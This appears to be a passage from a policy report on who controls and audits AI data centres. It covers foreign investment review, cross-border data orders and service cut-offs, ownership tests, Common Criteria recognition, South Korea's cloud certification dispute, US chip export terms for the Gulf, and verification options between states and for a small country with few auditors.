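A government can also review an investment before a foreign investor gains influence, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does. WilmerHale advises data centre developers that even a minority stake or a joint venture may lead to a review. So may a site near a listed military base or inside certain ports, or a data centre that serves as a landing point for undersea cables.

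In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell the land where it ran a cryptocurrency mine, within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. Cryptocurrency mines are physically much like data centres. In the order, Biden cited the mine's location and its foreign equipment, which might have been able to aid surveillance, but he did not claim that MineOne had spied on the base.

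US officials can also attach conditions when they approve a foreign owner. A foreign-owned company that wants classified defence work may have to sign a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with security clearances exercise the owner's voting rights and the owner keeps little more than the profits. This makes it much harder for the company to carry out secret instructions from the owner. A proxy agreement would suit an AI data centre with a foreign investor whose money the country needs, but the government would have to find capable proxies and check that they remain independent.

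The US Justice Department's Data Security Program covers some arrangements other than purchases. WilmerHale says developers should check whether contracts with vendors, staff or investors would give people from countries of concern access to data covered by the program.

France also reviews foreign investments. White & Case (2026) notes that the French rules may apply to data centres, and that they cover even investors from elsewhere in the EU who buy control of a French company.

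Investment review works best before construction, when a government can refuse the investment without disrupting anyone. It is less useful if the government of the investor's home country changes ten years later.

### Orders and cut-offs so far

Besides the Microsoft warrant, a recent cross-border order involved a European-owned company. In 2024, Canadian police ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. The company replied that French law forbade it to comply directly, but an Ontario judge upheld the order in 2025. The order applied to OVHcloud despite its French ownership because the company also had a business in Canada.

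Documented disclosures of files stored by foreign companies or governments are much rarer. Amazon Web Services says it has given the US government no such files from outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in 2025 that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French consent, but said this had not happened. Both companies want European business, and the law limits what they may publish about secret orders. US intelligence agencies reported roughly 290,000 foreign targets under Section 702 for 2024, but did not say how many involved data from European data centres.

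There seems to be no public record of an order to a data centre abroad under China's intelligence law, but the law's duty of secrecy makes this weak evidence of safety.

Service cut-offs are easier to confirm because the customer notices them. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. European law can therefore also lead an American company to cut off a customer in a third country.

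The clearest case involving AI began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the government was worried about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not identify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

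According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Other users waited until around 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The Commission treated the episode as support for its sovereignty plans, but rules on data centre ownership would have only partly helped. If Northfield's second site had belonged to a local company, its customers would still have lost Fable 5, because Anthropic controlled the model. They would have needed either a model whose weights they could keep and run on their own servers or a second developer in another country.

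For most customers, public evidence is now stronger for the risk of suddenly losing service than for the risk of having their files secretly disclosed. A sudden cut-off can also do more damage at once, because a warrant usually concerns a few accounts, whereas an export order or a sanction can end service for every affected customer on the same day.

### Whether ownership tests measure security

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has argued most forcefully against ownership tests. ITIF (2021) argued that the French rules on ownership and staff add nothing to security and rest on fear of the CLOUD Act. ITIF (2025) called SecNumCloud one of Europe's most protectionist digital regulations. An ownership test does not check whether a provider updates its software or monitors its administrators, and a French company can do both badly.

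Supporters of the ownership test reply that it addresses a different risk from a security audit. An auditor can confirm that only three administrators have the keys to a server, but a government may be able to order those three to use them, and stronger access controls would not prevent that. SecNumCloud also requires ordinary security tests, so a French company with poor security should fail despite its ownership.

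Both arguments are partly right, and a rough calculation shows where they conflict. Suppose a foreign provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year and a 0.5% chance of a harmful order from its home government. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1.5%. A domestic provider that faces no such order is safer only if its own chance of a breach is below 1.5%. If its security team is half as good and its chance of a breach is 2%, excluding the foreign provider makes the customer less safe. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so a government that imposes an ownership test should at least compare the breach records of the providers that pass it.

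A company's nationality also doesn't reliably show which governments can give it orders, as OVHcloud found in Canada. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence rules have let authorities in one member state order companies that offer services in the EU, including foreign ones, to produce electronic evidence, wherever they store the data. These rules weaken a European government's objection in principle to the CLOUD Act's reach across borders, although such a government can still worry about who uses such powers and for what.

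A better test is what the owner can technically do. SecNumCloud applies such a test to suppliers by requiring that they have no means of obtaining the data. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, a provider ordered to hand over stored files can supply only unreadable copies. This works well for backups and for checkpoints that nobody is using.

Keeping the encryption keys protects a customer less well in AI computing, because an accelerator has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run them. Confidential computing can hide the weights from the operator, but the customer then depends on the chip's maker, which also has an owner and a home government. The tax office at the second site could reasonably accept a foreign owner for stored tax records and keep the keys itself. To run a model there every day, the office would need a stronger reason to trust the owner, and another site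 that could take over if the owner's government ordered this one to stop.

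## Accepting another country's audit

The country of ten million that hosts Northfield's second site has 12 specialists for 60 data centres. Foreign auditors already examine many of the companies that run those sites, so the country could save a lot of work by accepting their results. How far it can rely on those results depends on who vouches for the auditor and how much of the evidence comes with them.

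### How a result crosses a border

A shared standard helps a little. If auditors in Finland and Singapore both use ISO/IEC 27001, the tax office knows which requirements each certificate is based on, but not whether the auditors were competent.

Accreditation bodies deal with this by examining one another. Assessors from several countries visit an accreditation body, read its files and watch it assess an audit firm. Bodies that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. A certificate from an accredited Finnish firm should then be as good as a local one. But the agreement binds only the accreditation bodies, so the tax office can still refuse the certificate.

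A foreign certificate depends on the accreditation body, the audit firm and the audit itself, and any of these can fail. Suppose 95% of accreditation bodies do their job properly, 95% of the firms they accredit are careful, and 95% of a careful firm's audits reach the right result. Only about 86% of certificates would then come from a correct audit by a careful firm that was properly accredited. A domestic system has the same weak points, but a government can investigate a failure at home much more easily.

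Governments can also agree by treaty to accept results from bodies that the other side designates. Most of these treaties cover products, such as the radio equipment in the FCC's reciprocity proposal. For classified work, allied governments also accept each other's security clearances of company premises, but those clearances come from a government, not from a private firm that the site's owner pays. No treaty appears to require a country to accept a foreign security audit of an AI data centre.

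### What the Common Criteria arrangement recognises

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A laboratory evaluates each product and a national body certifies it. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member countries accept each other's certificates within limits. The arrangement doesn't cover data centres, but it has run since 2000 and is good evidence of how far states will trust each other's security tests.

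The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). They describe how closely the evaluator examined a product, so one with a higher level is not necessarily more secure.

| Level | What the evaluator adds, in brief | Attacker assumed in testing | Accepted abroad without a joint profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1–2 | Functions, outline of the design, some tests | Basic | Yes |
| EAL3 | More of the design, and how the developer works | Basic | Only the part up to EAL2 |
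| EAL4 | Detailed design and samples of source code | Slightly above basic | Only the part up to EAL2 |
| EAL5 | A more rigorous description of the design | Moderate | Only the part up to EAL2 |
| EAL6–7 | Partly or fully mathematical proof of the design | High | Only the part up to EAL2 |

Members used to accept certificates up to EAL4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by Germany's cybersecurity authority BSI, sets out the narrower terms of September 2014. Members now accept certificates up to EAL2 and those based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. If Germany certifies an encryption device at EAL4 without such a profile, Japan has to accept only the part of the evaluation up to EAL2.

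The members agreed on this direction in Paris in 2012. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), two members objected to the EAL2 limit, but all supported joint profiles, which they expected to make results more repeatable and comparable. That reasoning is sound, because at higher levels results depend more on the evaluator's skill, and two good laboratories can disagree about the same product. A joint profile reduces this disagreement by specifying the tests.

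Secrecy is probably another reason states keep the highest levels to themselves. A laboratory can test a product against a highly skilled attacker only if it knows how such attackers work, and governments don't share their best methods. An earlier version of the Common Criteria arrangement also let members refuse a foreign certificate for a product that would protect classified information.

Smaller groups of states have gone further. Under a European agreement, SOG-IS (2010), members accepted each other's results at higher levels in certain technical domains, such as smart cards. The EU now has its own scheme, the EUCC, whose certificates are valid in every member state even at the higher levels. (CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has published procedures for running the EUCC alongside the CCRA.) EU members can accept each other's certificates partly because they share courts and laws,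 and their authorities review one another's work.

An operator worried about a foreign intelligence service gains little from a test against basic attackers. If states agreed on a similar arrangement for AI data centres, it would probably cover visitor logs, software updates and backups, but leave the management network and accelerator firmware to national inspectors.

### The dispute over South Korea's cloud certification

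South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) certifies cloud services for public bodies. Since 2023 it has had three levels. At the lowest, a provider can use software to keep government data apart from other customers' data, while the higher levels require separate equipment. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services have obtained certification at the lowest level.

That gives them access to only part of the market. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* explains that companies need at least the middle level to serve public and financial customers, and that the requirements cover where the provider keeps its data and staff. In its 2026 report on trade barriers, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) treated this as discrimination against foreign firms.

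American companies object mainly to the cost. In a letter to Korea's science ministry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that they would have to build a separate architecture for Korea, which it called a technical barrier to trade. A Korean provider already has its servers and engineers in the country, so the same rule costs it far less. ITIF's *South Korea’s Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) warned that Korea was considering similar rules for health care and education, which would close more of the market.

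Korea has real security reasons too. North Korean hackers regularly attack its government and companies. Separate equipment protects a ministry's files from other tenants, and Korean police can question an administrator who lives in Seoul. Keeping the data in Korea gives much less protection against an American order under the CLOUD Act.

The United States does not offer Korea the same concessions it wants from Korea. A CSAP certificate does not replace a FedRAMP assessment, and the Pentagon has its own limits on foreign staff. Korea's rules could still be disproportionate. There is a strong case for requiring separate equipment for defence ministry systems but only a weak one for school timetables, so the American complaint becomes stronger as the rules extend to less sensitive work.

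The dispute reached AI data centres this year. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), USTR added a section on AI infrastructure because the science ministry had restricted bidding for a supply of graphics processors in May 2025. In Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* (2026), a ministry official confirmed that only Korean companies could bid and attributed the decision to specific circumstances. The processors came from Nvidia, so the restriction affected who would run them but did not reduce Korea's dependence on American hardware. It looks more like industrial policy than a security measure, although Korean officials can also inspect local operators more easily.

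Korea is reforming the system. Providers used to need a second government security review as well as CSAP, and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes a plan to combine the two. BSA's *Korea* (2026), a submission from an American software industry group, warns that making CSAP "voluntary" would change little if the existing requirements stayed in place. The group wants Korea to recognise international certifications.

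Korean officials could accept a foreign auditor's evidence, rather than a certificate alone, for the controls that CSAP shares with international standards, and test only the remaining controls themselves. If four-fifths of the controls matched, this would remove most of the repeated work while keeping the controls aimed at North Korea.

### Security exceptions in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit discrimination between foreign and domestic companies, but they include an exception for security. For services, the exception lets a government take any action it "considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests" in three situations: supplying its armed forces, dealing with nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations.

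The main legal question is who decides whether the exception applies. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel interpreted the matching text for goods and held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, but should largely leave the choice of measures to the government if it acts in good faith. The United States disagrees and says each country decides for itself. In 2022, it refused to accept panel rulings that rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. American officials would therefore find it awkward to argue that Korea's security claims need a panel's approval.

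Korea may not need the exception. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods and leaves out governments' purchasing specifications, so the Chamber's phrase is a better description of an economic effect than of a legal breach. The main WTO duties on services do not apply when a government buys services for its own use. A separate WTO agreement covers government purchases, but only when the member has listed both the agency and the service, and it has its own security exception.

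The trade agreement between the United States and Korea has the strongest security exception, because a footnote requires a panel to find that the exception applies if a party invokes it. A formal challenge to CSAP would therefore probably fail. The United States has a better argument about private banks, because their purchases are not government purchases, but Korea could defeat that challenge too by invoking the exception.

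Political pressure is likely to matter more than any panel. Financial News (2026), a Korean newspaper, describes the USTR report as a sign of how hard the US government will push on trade. A country that changes its security standard to avoid tariffs has lost some control over that standard, even though no court has ruled against it.

### When the exporter sets the terms

In the Korean case, the buyer's government writes the requirements and a foreign seller objects. When a country needs American accelerators, the seller's government can set the requirements instead. The US Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can make security conditions part of the sale.

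In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a programme that let data centres abroad apply for a general approval instead of a licence for each shipment of chips (Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its guards, networks and staff checks, and show that no prohibited vendor was in its supply chain. It also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials and report every six months on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were.

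BIS also considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe use, so an operator could not apply entirely on its own. If Northfield's second site had applied, the tax office's government would have had to negotiate with the Commerce and State Departments. BIS planned to publish each approved site's name and location, but it would set the detailed conditions in a letter to the operator. A neighbouring country that wanted to rely on the American review could therefore have learned that a site was approved without necessarily learning the conditions it had to meet.

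In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this approach to most of the world. It would have sorted countries into tiers and offered approvals to trusted operators. Approved operators would have had baseline security obligations, some starting only in January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, 2025). These obligations were in the published regulations, so auditors in any country could have worked from the same text.

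That never happened. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Between those dates, BIS set terms case by case under older licensing rules, and much less of the detail was public.

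### The terms in the Gulf

In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these requirements, and two months later the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended that it do so.

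G42 says it would govern the chips through its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls it designed and US officials approved. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department acknowledged progress on it. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) also reports that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", which suggests some form of shared monitoring. Shared monitoring could be more useful than an occasional visit, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing what it would record and who could change the records.

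The terms then became much looser. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July, lets certain buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. These buyers are government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI) and their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain gained nothing from it.

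The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Under this condition, the UAE could secure its supply of chips by giving up domestic ownership of its main AI company, which is almost the opposite of what France and the European Commission are trying to achieve.

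Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July rule removed security protections as well as paperwork. It says G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions in the licences for earlier shipments. Those licences also limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, and that limit has lapsed too. The article found no sign of new Emirati security commitments in return.

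BIS has since closed part of this gap. Until November, it did not treat renting out computing power as an export, a position that *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 advisory opinion. The new rule's limit of about 750 H100s for Chinese customers applies to data centres worldwide, and operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over linked sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The July rule did not exempt approved buyers from such restrictions, so the limit should apply to G42 too.

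Enforcing it is harder than checking a shipment, because a Chinese customer can rent the chips through a company registered elsewhere. Somebody has to check the data centre's customer records against its actual workloads. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but one official cannot do that for a cluster of several gigawatts. According to a July headline in The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026), the head of BIS considered enforcement understaffed.

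| Terms | Who inspects | What is public | What the host country controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 data-centre programme | US officials, with on-site reviews | The general rules and approved sites, but not the conditions in each letter | Whether to give assurances and admit inspectors |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | US agencies; never enforced | Baseline security obligations | Its own law, within limits on chip supply |
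| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Not stated publicly | The buyers, the number of chips and the existence of conditions | Its own law; G42 runs the compliance system |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | No regular inspection of approved buyers in the rule | The approved buyers and G42's expiry date | Its own law and inspections, but not future supply |

A host government can always add its own requirements. It can also refuse to admit American inspectors, but it then risks losing the next shipment of chips. American leverage is strongest before delivery and weakens once thousands of chips are running in Abu Dhabi, although the operator will still want repairs, software and newer chips.

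Even a strict American inspection would not replace a local audit, because BIS wants to know whether chips or computing power are reaching China, and the tax office needs to know whether anyone can read its records. A data centre could account for every chip and still leave its BMCs reachable from any laptop.

The conditions also did not prevent the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026. Just Security reports that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in July, when missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again. It estimates that a UAE data centre would probably be less profitable than an American one if building were delayed by six months, non-IT construction costs rose by 10%, and war insurance cost 0.5% of the capital cost each year. On a $4 billion site, that insurance would cost $20 million a year. A computer-security audit does not cover the risk of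 missile strikes, so a customer has to judge the location separately and keep a copy of its models and data in another region.

### Checks between states that distrust each other

The UAE and the United States are partners. But if the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying and distrust measuring equipment the other had built.

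Current practice between the United States and China is much simpler. Terms that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for selling some chips to China rely on the buyer to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves. The test is reliable because it takes place there, but after delivery the United States depends largely on the buyer's word.

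Joint inspection teams would go further, and arms control offers a precedent. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rivals can therefore inspect each other's most sensitive sites for years, but the inspections may end when relations are worst.

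At a data centre, a joint team could count accelerators, check serial numbers, fix seals to racks and install cameras. The host could cover unrelated screens and cables, as chemical weapons inspectors already allow. Power use provides a rough check on the count. If each accelerator needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, 5,000 declared accelerators should draw about 7 megawatts. A reading of 10 megawatts would suggest more than 2,000 undeclared chips, or a very inefficient building. These methods use existing technology, but no two rival states appear to have tried them at an AI data centre.

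Both sides also have to trust the equipment that the team uses. In one method from nuclear verification, the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take five of the others home to dismantle. The host gains only if the device in use is altered and all five dismantled ones are clean. If t of the ten are altered, the chance of this is:

P = (t / 10) × C(10 − t, 5) / C(9, 5)

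The host's chance of success is highest, at 10%, if it alters one device, and falls to 9% if it alters two and 5% if it alters three. If it alters one device, it has a 50% chance of being caught. The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise an altered device when they take it apart.

Countries may not trust an inspection device if it contains a modern processor with billions of transistors. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton, therefore built a prototype radiation detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor simple enough to examine closely. A device that counts racks or limits outgoing data might be built in a similar way, but an AI accelerator could not.

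Attestation works commercially today, but Nvidia controls the keys behind its accelerators' signatures, so Chinese officials would have to trust an American company. The signed report also doesn't show which model a chip is training or for what purpose, only what state the chip is in. A government hiding a training run could also tamper with the chips.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to check the training itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would sample chips at random and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the recorded run could have produced those snapshots. This could detect a large undeclared run without an inspector watching every chip. The method needs chips that reliably save the snapshots, a way to repeat the calculations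 without exposing the developer's secrets, and some means of finding undeclared chips. All three are still research problems at the scale of a leading AI data centre.

Rival states could check how many chips a declared site has and roughly how much power it uses, but they could not yet prove to each other what those chips are computing.

### Options for a country with few auditors

The country with 60 data centres has far less leverage than the United States, but it can use its 12 specialists in several ways. At 45 working weeks each, they provide 540 specialist-weeks a year. A full audit takes 24 specialist-weeks, and reviewing another auditor's evidence takes about six.

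| Option | Specialist-weeks a year for 60 sites | What the government learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept foreign certificates, one day's check each | 12 | That an accredited firm found a standard met | No raw evidence |
| Rely on the chip exporter's inspections | Very few | Possibly only that the exporter approved | The exporter looks for diverted chips, not threats to local data |
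| Review foreign auditors' evidence | 360 | How the auditor tested, and some repeated results | Foreign auditors still see every weakness |
| Audit ten sites fully and review the other 50 | 540 | The most about the sites that matter most | No spare staff |
| Audit every site | 1,440 | The most about all sites | Needs 32 specialists |

Certificates are a reasonable choice for products and low-risk sites. Cyprus joined the Common Criteria arrangement in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. This lets it use other members' certificates without running its own certification scheme. Nothing similar exists for data centres, but a country could get much the same effect by listing in law the foreign accreditation bodies it trusts, and it should keep the right to remove any of them.

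Pooling auditors with neighbours would allow more specialisation but wouldn't ease the shortage. Three such countries would have 36 specialists for 180 data centres, the same ratio as each has alone. Together, though, they could assign three people to work only on accelerator firmware, while one country with 12 generalists might have nobody who does. They would also have to let each other's staff see their security weaknesses, which is easier for countries with no serious quarrels.

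A small country can also specialise in one narrow area and use that expertise to its advantage. Singapore runs a security label for consumer devices and has signed recognition agreements for it with Finland, Germany and South Korea. An equivalent for data centres might be a laboratory that tests cooling controllers well enough for larger countries to want its results.

The mixed option makes the best use of the 12 specialists. They would fully audit the ten most sensitive sites, including the one that holds the tax records, and review foreign evidence from the other 50. Operators would have to agree in their contracts to hand over the auditor's samples and test results. This plan leaves no time for illness, training or a serious incident, so the country should start with perhaps six full audits and add more as it hires. Six full audits and 54 reviews would take 468 specialist-weeks and leave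 72 in reserve.
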